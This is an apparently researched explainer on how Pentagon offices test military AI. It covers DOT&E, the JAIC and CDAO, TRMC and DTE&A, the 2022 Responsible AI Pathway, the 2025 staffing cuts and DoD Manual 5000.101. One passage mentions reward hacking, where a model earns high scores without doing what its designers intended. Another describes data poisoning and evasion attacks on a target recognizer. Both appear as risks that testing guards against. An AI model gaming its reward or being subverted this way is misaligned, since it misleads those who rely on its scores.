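# DOT&amp;E's work with the JAIC, the CDAO and the Test Resource Management Center on testing military AI

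## Which Pentagon offices test AI, and how did they work together before 2022?

Several offices in the United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon) share the work of testing artificial intelligence (AI). The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an abbreviation for both the official and the official's staff, independently judges whether weapons and other military systems work in realistic use. The Test Resource Management Center (TRMC) plans and funds test ranges and facilities. Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments (DTE&A) guides testing during a system's development. From 2018 to 2022, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) worked alongside these offices, building AI tools, promoting AI across the armed forces and running its own test team. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the JAIC in 2022 and has been called the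 Super Intelligence Office (SIO) since autumn 2026.

No single office is in charge of AI testing. DOT&E can reject a test plan, but it relies on others for ranges, instruments and specialized AI software, so testing depends heavily on how well the offices cooperate.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing is meant to find faults in a system and check it against the contract's requirements. Suppose a company writes a program that picks out armored vehicles in drone video. Its engineers run the program on thousands of stored images whose contents they already know. They count the vehicles it finds and the tractors it mistakes for tanks, correct the faults, and compare the score with the specification. Developmental testing can also include flights on a real drone.

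A high score on stored images does not show whether a drone crew using the recognizer will find the right targets in time. Operational testing examines this by giving the same recognizer to an ordinary crew, in rain and low cloud, against an opponent who hides vehicles under netting. The recognizer may do worse than it did on the stored images. Even if it does just as well, the crew may fail because they believe its false alarms or, after a few of those, stop looking at the display. DOT&E's *Introduction* to its annual report for fiscal year 2021 lists the conditions for such a test: the people who will use the system, the expected physical environment, the intended tactics, and threats that accurately copy those of a likely adversary. The testers judge effectiveness (whether the mission succeeds), suitability (whether the unit can operate and maintain the system) and survivability (whether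 the system and its operator withstand attack, including cyberattack).

AI makes it harder to reason from one kind of test to the other. In an October 2021 talk, *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, Pinelis (2021) warned that testers can cover only a fraction of the situations an AI system may meet, and that generalizing from the results is "difficult to impossible". Even if the recognizer performs well over desert and over snow, testers can't be sure how it will perform at the edge of a forest.

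Traditionally the contractor tests first, then the developmental testers, then the operational testers. DOT&E had argued against this strict sequence for years. In its *FY 2020 Annual Report*, director Robert Behler wrote that combining the stages could cut the time to field major weapons by as much as 40 percent, since some developmental trials produce data good enough for the operational evaluation. In the drone example, a crew would try an early version of the recognizer in bad weather while it was still cheap to change. Behler did not propose dropping the final operational test, because testers cannot answer every operational question with early trials.

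### Powers and reporting lines

*Digital Engineering for Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, 2024) reproduces an organization chart that places the director of DOT&E in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, alongside the under secretaries. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the director as the Secretary's senior adviser on operational and live fire testing. (Live fire tests use real munitions to find out how much damage a system can take or inflict.) The director must also report to Congress every year under section 139 of title 10 of the United States Code, which DOT&E's *FY 2019 Annual Report* (2019) cites on its title page.

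The military services run operational tests through their own agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. DOT&E's influence comes from its power to approve test plans. DOT&E listed its main powers in a budget document for fiscal year 2020. It approves each program's test and evaluation master plan, which sets out how the program will test its system, and then the plans for individual operational tests. It also oversees how the services carry out those tests and reports the results to the Secretary and Congress before the decision to go into full production. A major program may not go beyond low-rate production until its operational testing is complete.

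DOT&E has these powers only over the programs under its oversight, which numbered 237 on September 30, 2021, according to the *Executive Summary* of its fiscal 2021 report. That fiscal year it approved 26 master plans and 56 individual test plans. It sometimes rejects a plan, as it did in fiscal 2020 with a live fire plan for the Navy's new guided missile frigate, which it approved only after changes. DOT&E has less control over programs that use accelerated purchasing routes. In fiscal 2021 it reviewed 47 test strategies from such programs and certified 33 as appropriate, but it never received another 35. This gap matters for AI testing because these routes are attractive for software, including AI.

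TRMC and DTE&A belong to a different chain, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The *2021 Year in Review* (2021) from DDR&E (AC), the directorate for advanced capabilities that then housed both offices, describes what each did. TRMC invested in test infrastructure through eight portfolios, one of them for autonomy and AI. Part of that portfolio used AI to test other things. For example, a data analysis system called CHEETAS cut the time needed to process data from one Air Force flight test from hours to minutes. This helps testers but does not show whether an AI system itself can be trusted. The portfolio came closer to that question in its work with the Department of Transportation on how to test autonomous vehicles safely and assess users' trust in them.

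DTE&A worked directly on programs. In fiscal 2021 it delivered 10 independent assessments of developmental testing and supported the development, review and approval of 11 developmental test strategies. These strategies form part of the master plans that go to DOT&E, so both offices handle the same plan for every large program. DTE&A also set up workshops on AI testing and working groups on autonomous systems.

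The JAIC had money and expertise but little authority over anyone else. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the Pentagon set up the center in June 2018 to speed the adoption of AI. Its budget grew from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $278.2 million in fiscal 2021, and a 2021 law required its director to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Yet the 2018 memorandum that established it only "highly encouraged" the services to collaborate on new AI projects, though it required them to coordinate at the outset on those above $15 million a year.

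### The JAIC's own test team

Jane Pinelis led the JAIC's Test, Evaluation, and Assessment team. In a May 2020 announcement, the JAIC said the team was responsible for algorithm, system and operational testing of every AI product the center made, and for test standards and procedures across the whole center. The team also planned to include ethical questions in design and developmental testing from the start. It was still short of staff, and the JAIC used the same announcement to appeal for testers and analysts.

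The team's first purchase was a test "harness", software that feeds test data to a model and measures its accuracy and other qualities. The team bought it for the Joint Logistics initiative, one of six areas in which the JAIC developed AI. One of the initiative's projects used maintenance records to predict which aircraft would need an unusually long stay in the workshop. The harness ran vendors' models on representative test data, and the team used the scores to recommend which models to field. The harness worked on the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared cloud platform for AI development. According to GAO, the platform reached initial operation only in March 2021, so the purchase also served as a trial of how to load, store and update test software on a platform still under construction. The JAIC planned to extend the harness to its other initiatives and eventually to testers across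 the department.

A harness of this type automates the first half of the drone example, the scoring on known data. Pinelis presented a framework of "tactical testing" for the second half. It consists of small, frequent trials that vary the setting and the threat, stress one part of the mission at a time, and build toward the formal operational test. Testers measure perceptual, procedural and executive decisions. For the drone, these might be whether the shape is a tank, how to keep the camera on it, and whether following it serves the mission. Under the framework, failures should also be "graceful", since no one can test for everything. For example, a recognizer that becomes unreliable in fog should alert the crew instead of marking targets at random.

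In February 2021 the JAIC turned to outside testers. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* reported a request for proposals with a ceiling of more than $249 million, for services open to the Defense Department and "the entire U.S. government". The ceiling limited total orders and does not show how much was spent. The JAIC wanted several blanket purchase agreements, which let an office order services from vendors without holding a new open competition each time. Pinelis presented the agreements as a way across the "valley of death", where promising technology stalls before reaching troops because it lacks funding and a contract. The agreements also suited "JAIC 2.0", officials' name for the center's shift from building AI products to helping the rest of the department adopt them.

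Pinelis listed services including data set curation, harness development, human factors testing, attacks on AI models, tests for emergent behavior and operational testing. Operational testing was close to DOT&E's own work, but DOT&E kept its authority. DOT&E had described itself in its fiscal 2020 report as the "sole independent source" of authoritative operational test findings, and a vendor's results could at most inform its verdict on a program under oversight.

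### The record of JAIC and DOT&E cooperation

The JAIC had no visible role when DOT&E first took an interest in testing AI. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2019 Annual Report*, Behler wrote that his office and TRMC had funded more research into methods for testing AI and machine learning. He did not mention the JAIC, which was then more than a year old. He did not mention it in the introduction to the fiscal 2020 report either, although he complained there that the Pentagon lacked the skills to test AI-driven systems.

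In its fiscal 2021 report, sent to Congress in January 2022, DOT&E announced that it was "teaming up" with the JAIC and the under secretary for research and engineering on a roadmap for testing AI and autonomous systems. DOT&E argued that industry's methods were informative but did not cover systems that must work in degraded environments and inform decisions critical to national security. Pinelis had given a similar account in an October 2021 talk, but named only DOT&E and the JAIC as the roadmap's builders. She listed seven aims, including testing throughout a system's life, new test methods, shared infrastructure and a workforce trained in both AI and testing. Neither account gives a deadline or a lead office.

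Pinelis also named the partners in each strand of current work. With laboratories, universities and contractors left out, the pattern among the three Pentagon offices looks like this:

| Work under way in October 2021 | JAIC | DOT&E | TRMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for AI and autonomy | yes | yes | |
| Research on how people and AI systems work together | yes | yes | |
| Research on sequential test design (planning each test from the results of the last) | | yes | |
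| Framework for operational and "tactical" testing | yes | | |
| Test harness | yes | | yes |
| Test data capability | yes | | yes |
| "T&E Factory" | yes | | yes |

On this list, the JAIC shared its practical tools with TRMC and its planning and research with DOT&E. The exception is the framework for operational testing, which the JAIC appears to have drafted alone, even though operational testing is DOT&E's own subject. DOT&E was only then organizing itself for such work. In the summer of 2021 it created a division for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, but the first tasks it announced for the division were guidance on cybersecurity testing and on validating simulations.

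Citing the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, GAO listed DOT&E among the key offices that collaborated with the JAIC, but it described no joint project. GAO also surveyed 39 organizations, including DOT&E, between June and October 2021. It published the ratings by type of organization, so DOT&E's own ratings can't be identified. Respondents reported 101 working connections with the JAIC and rated 49 percent of them as collaboration to only a "little" or "some" extent. Respondents from 20 organizations said that unclear roles and responsibilities hindered collaboration.

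The documented links between DOT&E and the JAIC before 2022 are therefore limited to a roadmap in preparation and a shared line of research. Neither Pinelis's talk nor DOT&E's introductions and summary for these years describe a joint test or a JAIC product whose test plan DOT&E approved. The two offices may have done such work out of public view, since informal discussion was the most common form of collaboration in GAO's survey.

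### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The JAIC finished little of this work before the CDAO replaced it. On December 8, 2021, the deputy secretary ordered the creation of the CDAO, which, like the JAIC, would report directly to the deputy secretary. The new office began limited operations in February 2022, and the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office Celebrates First Year* (2023) dates its formal establishment to June 1, 2022. The CDAO inherited the JAIC's test work that month, when the department also issued its Responsible AI Pathway, a plan that assigned AI testing tasks to several offices.

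The CDAO may no longer report directly to the deputy secretary. In 2025 it was reportedly moved under the under secretary for research and engineering, which would put it in the same chain of command as TRMC and DTE&A. The three could then share tools and money more easily, and DOT&E, outside that chain, would be the only tester with no stake in the under secretary's programs. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, names Cameron Stanley as the official in charge but does not say who Stanley reports to.

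The name change followed a September 2026 executive order in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanley said that existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption. The office's website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil and lost much of its detail. Earlier versions of its leadership page had named other officials and posts, but by late November it listed only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons did not give Vincent an updated account of the office's structure. The site no longer shows who, if anyone, holds Pinelis's former post of AI test chief.

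## What did the 2022 Responsible AI Pathway ask of DOT&amp;E and the other offices?

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 put CDAO in charge of most of the Pentagon's AI testing tasks. DOT&E was mainly a coordinating partner, and TRMC was involved only in the task on test ranges. None of these tasks had a deadline. The Pathway also included plans to staff CDAO's responsible AI office and oversight bodies such as DOT&E. By 2026 most posts in CDAO's office were vacant, and the department had deliberately cut DOT&E.

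### From ethical principles to numbered tasks

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which military AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed them and set six priority areas, or tenets, for putting them into practice. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) lists the tenets as governance, warfighter trust, product and acquisition, requirements validation, the responsible AI ecosystem, and workforce. The 47-page Pathway divides the tenets into 64 numbered tasks called lines of effort. The first digit of each number identifies the tenet, so line 2.1.1 belongs to warfighter trust.

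Each line of effort has an office of primary responsibility, which leads the work, and may list other offices that the lead must coordinate with. According to an October 2026 GAO report on Responsible AI, CDAO provides central guidance and policy, while the department's components (the services, agencies and other major parts) carry out the work. The components must also find the people and resources for their own lines of effort, which came with no budget.

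### The lines on testing

Four lines under warfighter trust cover the main testing work. In the table, "R&E" means the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which includes TRMC and DTE&A.

| Line | Task | Lead | In coordination with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Framework for testing AI | CDAO | R&E, DOT&E |
| 2.1.2 | Toolkit for AI test and evaluation | CDAO | R&E, DOT&E |
| 2.1.3 | Test range environment and repository of tools | CDAO | TRMC |
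| 2.1.4 | Templates for test and evaluation master plans, and updated rules | R&E | CDAO, DOT&E |

The framework in line 2.1.1 covers test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the Pentagon's umbrella term for checking AI. Verification means checking whether developers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its purpose. For the drone recognizer, a framework could specify which trials to run at each stage, and a toolkit could supply the software for scoring the model. The range environment would give a crew a realistic place to use the recognizer. The templates would help the program office describe the testing in its master plan.

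DOT&E approves such plans, but R&E leads the work on templates. This makes some sense, since DTE&A handles the plans' developmental half. As a result, though, DOT&E leads none of the four lines, including the one closest to its own powers.

Three more lines concern testing. Line 2.1.6 was for research on new test methods. Line 4.2.2 was for testable requirements. Testers cannot measure a principle such as "governable" until someone turns it into a requirement, for example that a drone crew can switch off the recognizer within two seconds. Line 4.2.3 was for contract guidance, which matters to testers because a vendor may refuse to show them its training data or model unless the contract requires it to.

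The Pathway set no dates for the testing lines, so nobody could show that a lead office was late. It did set dates for other work. According to FCW, the officials who led Responsible AI work in each component had a year to send CDAO their best AI use cases, along with failures and ways to reduce risk. They also owed CDAO another report within six months.

### What "in coordination with" requires

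"In coordination with" ordinarily means that the lead office must consult the other office and hear its objections before finishing the work. The lead does not have to accept those objections, and the other office does not have to contribute staff, money or text.

If CDAO drafts a framework that DOT&E considers too lenient for combat systems, the Pathway's coordination wording doesn't let DOT&E block it. But DOT&E can reject the master plan of a program that relies on the framework, using a power that comes from outside the Pathway. CDAO therefore has a practical reason to settle disagreements early. CDAO has less leverage if DOT&E fails to take part, since it must then either wait or finish without the operational testers' advice.

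The range line has a different weakness, because CDAO leads it but TRMC plans and funds the ranges. Consultation would not build a test environment unless TRMC also chose to fund it.

CDAO moved under R&E in August 2025, according to GAO. The move reduced some of these problems because one official can now direct every office in the table except DOT&E.

The department also had a standing forum for coordination, the Responsible AI Working Council, which began in May 2021. CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). They blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway, and Air Force officials struggled to learn what other components were doing. The council has resumed meeting but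 still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets. Work on the testing lines may have continued during the gap, since the testing offices could still talk to each other directly.

### How DOT&E took up the task

DOT&E gave itself a larger role than the Pathway had given it. Its *Strategy Implementation Plan* of April 24, 2023, set out five "pillars" of reform for the whole testing community (DOT&E, 2023). In the foreword, the director, Nickolas Guertin, wrote that the strategy behind the plan aligned with the Pathway. He also stressed the need to keep evaluating systems that change over time.

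The fourth pillar covers digital twins (detailed digital models that receive data from the physical objects they represent), AI, and software-heavy systems. The AI part starts with drift, in which a model's behavior changes because real-world data no longer resemble its training data. A vehicle recognizer trained on summer images may do worse after the first snow, even though its code hasn't changed. A single operational test before fielding would miss this, so DOT&E wanted testers to keep assessing systems once they were in use. It also wanted them to evaluate "ethical performance", meaning whether a system meets the department's AI principles.

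The plan refers to three AI actions but lists only two. The first was to identify the research needed to test AI systems adequately, including research on how to organize AI red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. One suggested topic was how to write verifiable requirements that include the ethical principles, which is much the same problem as the one in line 4.2.2 of the Pathway. The second action was to write a Defense Department manual with policies, standards, metrics and a risk-based framework for assessing AI systems.

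Unlike the Pathway's testing lines, both actions had yearly targets:

| Action | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needs | Define a use case and identify gaps | Plan how to close the gaps and allocate resources | Begin the research, with a pilot or demonstration |
| Manual | Draft it | Issue guidance and show it working on an AI program | Update it and apply it to real acquisition programs |

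The first column was ambitious, because fiscal 2023 had only about five months left when the plan came out. DOT&E specifically promised only one AI activity for that year, which was to hold "innovation brainstorming sessions". Its proposed measure of success, "resolution of shortfalls necessary to test AI", had no baseline or number. DOT&E described its measures as suggestions and intended to agree on firmer ones with the rest of the testing community for a 2024 update.

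DOT&E wrote that success in AI would depend on close coordination with TRMC, DTE&A, CDAO and the services' test agencies. This made TRMC a partner in AI testing as a whole, whereas the Pathway had included it only for the range environment. DOT&E gave TRMC primary responsibility for range modernization and test data. It did not assign the lead for AI to another office, and it presented the two actions as work it had started itself.

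Under the Pathway, CDAO was to lead a testing framework and R&E was to lead the updated rules, both with DOT&E's help. DOT&E now planned a manual with its own framework and policies, which overlapped with that work. The two efforts could complement each other if CDAO concentrated on methods and DOT&E on what it would accept in an operational test, but neither the Pathway nor DOT&E's plan set that boundary.

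### Staffing CDAO's responsible AI office

Line 1.1.1 of the Pathway called for fully staffing CDAO's responsible AI office. A 2023 memorandum authorized 10 positions, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026, almost four years after the department issued the Pathway, CDAO had filled only three, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. According to Bot Mutiny, CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the organization restructured after its move under R&E.

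Vacancies at the office, called the Responsible AI Division, left few people to support the work, but they cannot explain all the delays elsewhere because the office was not responsible for carrying out every line. CDAO's records for April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 lines as incomplete, so about 55 percent were complete. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with the department's own goals of 56 percent for fiscal 2024, 76 percent for fiscal 2025 and 84 percent for fiscal 2026. The department was still just short of its goal for fiscal 2024, which had ended in September 2024. The total does not show how much of the testing work was complete. A finished line is also weak evidence of safer AI, because GAO found that CDAO counted completed tasks but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself.

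GAO's survey of 10 components, each reporting on one AI use case, better shows what happened in practice. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. That is a poor sign for line 4.2.2, since testers cannot check a system against requirements that do not exist. Seven respondents expected someone to continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind industry's proprietary models, a problem that contract guidance might have eased. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. GAO cautioned that 10 cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI use cases by February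 2026.

GAO recommended that CDAO define the working council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and address the Responsible AI workforce's needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. EconoTimes reported that they were still open in late October 2026, with no completion date. The agreement may not lead to hiring soon, given what CDAO officials had said about the vacancies. GAO also urged Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing. According to GAO, the department had only partially concurred with three of these, which covered defining, identifying and planning for the AI workforce.

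In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the military an "AI first" force. According to GAO, the strategy also specified that Responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth told CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy, so CDAO may revise the Pathway's unfinished lines of effort instead of completing them as written.

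### The 2025 cut to DOT&E

Line 1.1.5 called for staffing the bodies that oversee Responsible AI, including DOT&E. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions." The order cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. It also eliminated all but one senior executive position and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces.

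DOT&E issued six layoff notices between June and October 2025. In November, a temporary spending law paused layoffs across the government, and staffing partially recovered.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives some support to both sides. The reorganization streamlined some processes, and DOT&E gained a technical director and a new section for space and strategic warfare. But GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list in 2025. For that many programs, a cut from 126 civilian posts to 30 would raise the average from about 1.4 programs per post to almost six. This is only a rough guide to workload, because some posts were administrative and the office later regained some staff. DOT&E's list had also shrunk, from 237 programs in September 2021, but by far less than the authorized workforce.

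The sharpest criticism in GAO's review came from DOT&E's own action officers, the staff who assess individual programs. They had a stake in the outcome, but they were also best placed to see what the office was missing. They told GAO they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified programs harder to oversee.

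They also raised a concern that matters for AI, that the services might avoid some operational and live fire tests by using the "middle tier" purchasing route, which is meant to field systems quickly. Even before its staff was cut, DOT&E had never received many of the test strategies it expected from accelerated programs, and the smaller staff has less time to pursue them.

The staffing figures cover the whole office, so they do not show how many AI specialists left. The wording of Hegseth's order probably left AI work more exposed to cuts than DOT&E's core duties. The law requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans and report to Congress, while only department policy called for it to help CDAO with a framework or toolkit. In June 2026 DOT&E was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

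## How do CDAO's test frameworks relate to DOT&amp;E's rules?

CDAO's frameworks advise on testing AI, while DOT&E's manual sets binding rules for operational and live fire tests. The two are largely compatible. DTE&A's guidebook for developmental testers also draws on the frameworks, and all three sets of documents favor testing that starts early and continues once a system is in service. The biggest gaps concern generative AI, which the manual excludes, and models that change after fielding. The manual lets each program decide which changes require a new operational test.

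### The August 2023 workshop

DOT&E held a workshop on AI testing on August 24 and 25, 2023, with CDAO, TRMC, DTE&A and the Principal Director for Trusted AI and Autonomy, an official under R&E. The nearly 100 attendees compared existing test frameworks and discussed six topics in smaller groups.

A team at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, had developed one of the frameworks, SEPTAR, for DTE&A. Pomales (2023) lists DOT&E, CDAO, TRMC and the Army Test and Evaluation Command among the organizations that advised the team. The offices could evidently cooperate on a framework, but CDAO and DOT&E were also writing separate guidance.

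Participants concluded that testers should join a program early, and that programs should extend their existing test plans instead of writing new ones for AI. They also recommended a "golden" test set that developers never see. If the drone recognizer's developers can see its final test images, they may tune the recognizer to those images, perhaps without meaning to, and it will then score better on the test than it does over a battlefield.

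Participants also said it was unclear who is responsible for responsible AI. For example, if a drone crew must be able to switch off the recognizer, the program office has to ask for the switch, the contractor has to build it, and two sets of testers have to check it. If nobody asks for it, each group can assume that another is handling it.

In October 2023 Alexander, DOT&E's AI chief, warned that the services might field AI systems before testers had worked out how to test them adequately. DOT&E was developing a risk-based framework with eight steps modeled on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management process. It planned to try the framework first on an unmanned underwater vehicle and to develop more use cases with CDAO, DTE&A and TRMC.

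DOT&E had also reviewed the research on AI testing. In its fiscal 2023 report, it wrote that many tools existed for tasks such as detecting drift and simulating attacks, but that testers still had too little information to evaluate operational and ethical performance. That year it produced a "best practices" guide to testing AI-enabled systems, although CDAO was already preparing guidance on the same subject.

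### CDAO's four frameworks

CDAO wanted to help testers who were not AI specialists. Its plans in CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) included frameworks for responsible AI, trustworthy autonomy and assurance cases (structured arguments that a system can be relied on). They also included the "tactical" testing that Pinelis had promoted at the JAIC. The set that CDAO (2024) announced in May 2024 was shorter. It had four frameworks, shown here with questions that testers might ask about the recognizer:

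| Framework | Main subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Data, bias, resilience, drift | Does it find tanks in unfamiliar images? |
| Systems integration | Reliability, compatibility, security | Does it still work when the video link is poor? |
| Human-systems integration | Trust, mental workload, transparency | Does the crew notice its mistakes? |
| Operational testing | Effectiveness, suitability, survivability | Does the crew find hidden vehicles in time? |

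CDAO presents the frameworks on its resource page as guides to what a test and evaluation strategy should consider. A tester can use them to draft a strategy, which DOT&E may accept or reject.

CDAO planned to follow the frameworks with technical papers on methods and metrics, then guidebooks and "codebooks" for particular uses. According to the slides in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), the aim was to get testers without AI expertise to 80 to 90 percent of a solution. In its May 2024 announcement, CDAO still described the guidebooks and codebooks as future work.

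The frameworks are not binding. A tester can cite them when asking for more winter images, but a program manager can refuse. CDAO recognized this weakness, and its slides include a plan to give testers more leverage in negotiations by turning best practices into policy.

CDAO's operational testing framework of April 2024 is the closest to DOT&E's work. CDAO defines operational testing much as DOT&E does, with the same three qualities for testers to judge.

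CDAO's slides list five features of AI that make existing test problems worse. In the case of the recognizer, they could cause trouble in these ways:

- Complex decision-making: the recognizer weighs shapes, shadows and backgrounds together, and testers cannot try every combination.
- Black-box algorithms: testers can see that the recognizer missed a tank but not why, so they struggle to predict the next miss.
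- Gamification and reward hacking: a model can earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. If developers reward it only for finding tanks, it may mark every large object as a tank.
- Agile, iterative development: the contractor may deliver a new version before testers have finished with the old one.
- Overfitting to training data: the recognizer may have learned quirks of its training images, such as tanks always standing on sand.

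CDAO's answer was to test earlier ("shift left") and to continue testing after deployment ("shift right"). Both are expensive, and CDAO acknowledged that AI makes it harder to decide how much testing is enough.

DOT&E's part in writing the operational testing framework is hard to trace. Line 2.1.1 of the Pathway had made DOT&E a coordinating partner for such a framework, but CDAO credited only itself in the announcement, and DOT&E did not mention the frameworks when it listed its AI work for fiscal 2024.

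### What DOT&E's manual requires

DOT&E's binding rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024. DOT&E had already drafted the manual in fiscal 2023, so it was not based on CDAO's finished frameworks. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*, Freeman and Kerr (2024) describe how a university team reviewed and edited six of DOT&E's policy documents, apparently including this one, and planned a companion guide for each. The manual came out about ten weeks after the end of fiscal 2024, the Implementation Plan's target year for issuing guidance.

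The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every purchasing route, including the accelerated ones. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the recognizer does. Programs that DOT&E oversees need its approval for any exception.

The Pentagon's overhaul of acquisition and test policy in 2025 and 2026 may have changed these duties. The manual takes many of its procedures from DoD Instruction 5000.98, the general policy on operational and live fire testing, so a revision of that instruction could change what programs must do even if the manual stayed the same.

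The manual, as issued, clarified a division of responsibilities that the Pathway and the Implementation Plan had left unclear. CDAO issues guidance on test methods and on how to write testable requirements that reflect the ethical principles. It also coordinates with R&E and DOT&E on shared tools. R&E approves the developmental test strategies of certain major programs and advises on others. DOT&E keeps its power over operational and live fire test plans, so CDAO has no say in whether a particular operational test is good enough.

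The manual answers the workshop's question about responsible AI less completely. The test strategy must show how the system follows the five ethical principles, and operational testers must consider those principles. Testers and those who write the strategy can consult CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit for details. But the manual does not name an office to certify that a system is responsible.

#### Data and scores

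The manual distinguishes four kinds of data set:

| Data set | Purpose | Developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check its learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Assess the trained model | Yes |
| Independent test | Judge its operational performance | No |

The independent set is essentially the workshop's golden set. It must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. For the recognizer, these could show snow, smoke or a type of camouflage missing from the training images. The program manager and operational testers together appoint a "trusted agent", who works with the testers to choose and maintain the test data.

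The manual says in one place that developers and testers will share the test data sets, but in another it requires test organizations to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The second passage probably refers to the independent set, but a contractor could argue otherwise.

Test strategies must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose testers run the recognizer on 1,000 images, of which 50 show a tank. It marks 60 images as showing a tank, and 40 of them do. Its precision, the share of marked images that show a tank, is 40/60, or 67 percent. Its recall, the share of tank images it finds, is 40/50, or 80 percent. It also correctly leaves 930 images unmarked, so its accuracy is (40 + 930)/1,000, or 97 percent. A recognizer that never marked an image would find no tanks but still be 95 percent accurate, because 950 of the images don't show one.

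The manual sets no passing score for any of these measures. A suitable score depends on the mission, because a number of false alarms that may be acceptable in a scouting system would be intolerable in one that chooses targets for missiles. The program must therefore explain how it will tailor its metrics to the mission.

The manual requires program managers to give test organizations access to the model's training data and technical specifications. It also tells test organizations to work with the program manager on contract terms for this access. Such terms could help with the Air Force's complaint about industry's proprietary models, but only if the program gets them into the contract before the contractor starts work.

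#### The whole system and its users

The manual requires tests of the integrated system, while operational and live fire testing "may include" tests of the model on its own. This fits DOT&E's interest in missions. A recognizer that works on a large server may lose accuracy when engineers compress it to fit a drone's small computer, and testers must consider such effects. CDAO's model framework is most useful for the earlier tests of the model alone, which the manual leaves optional.

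Most of the workshop's advice on paperwork was also adopted. Programs cover AI testing in their usual strategy and test plans, but they must add a data management plan, along with data cards and model cards that briefly describe their data and models. These requirements overlap with line 2.1.4 of the Pathway, which gave R&E the lead on templates and updated rules.

Operational testers must examine whether users can predict what the system will do, interpret its decisions and react to unexpected behavior. DOT&E had explored this at a fiscal 2024 workshop on trust in autonomous and AI systems. According to DOT&E, participants shared their experience of operational testing and discussed how to measure warfighters' trust and responsible AI.

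Razin and Alexander (2024) distinguish trust from trustworthiness in *Developing AI Trust*. They argue that discussion of trustworthiness centers on the technology, and they look instead at how people come to trust a system. The manual requires testers to evaluate users' confidence in a system but doesn't specify a scale for measuring it.

For AI, the manual requires live fire testing, usually associated with explosives, to include attacks on the model and its data. One such attack is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training or test data, for instance by labeling tanks as trucks. Another is evasion, such as painting a tank with a pattern that fools the recognizer. CDAO's model and systems integration frameworks also cover resilience and security, so developers can look for these weaknesses before the final test.

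### How DTE&A's guidebook uses the frameworks

Testers need more detail than the manual gives. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that instructions and manuals set out what the Pentagon requires, while guidebooks add detail. DTE&A contributed the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which came out in February 2025, two months after the manual, for government teams that plan and run developmental tests.

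The guidebook's section on CDAO's four frameworks runs about nine pages and includes a table of recommended actions for a program's test strategy, arranged by topics in human-systems integration. It also shows the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, military strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making. CDAO's definition of human-systems testing follows much the same sequence, with testers examining whether AI helps people observe and understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions.

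A developmental team testing the recognizer could break the crew's work into these steps. The team might find that the program spots a tank quickly but that its cluttered display delays the crew's decision. The contractor could then fix the display before the operational test. For this reason, DTE&A wants testers involved early and their measurements used to shape both the system and the way the military plans to use it.

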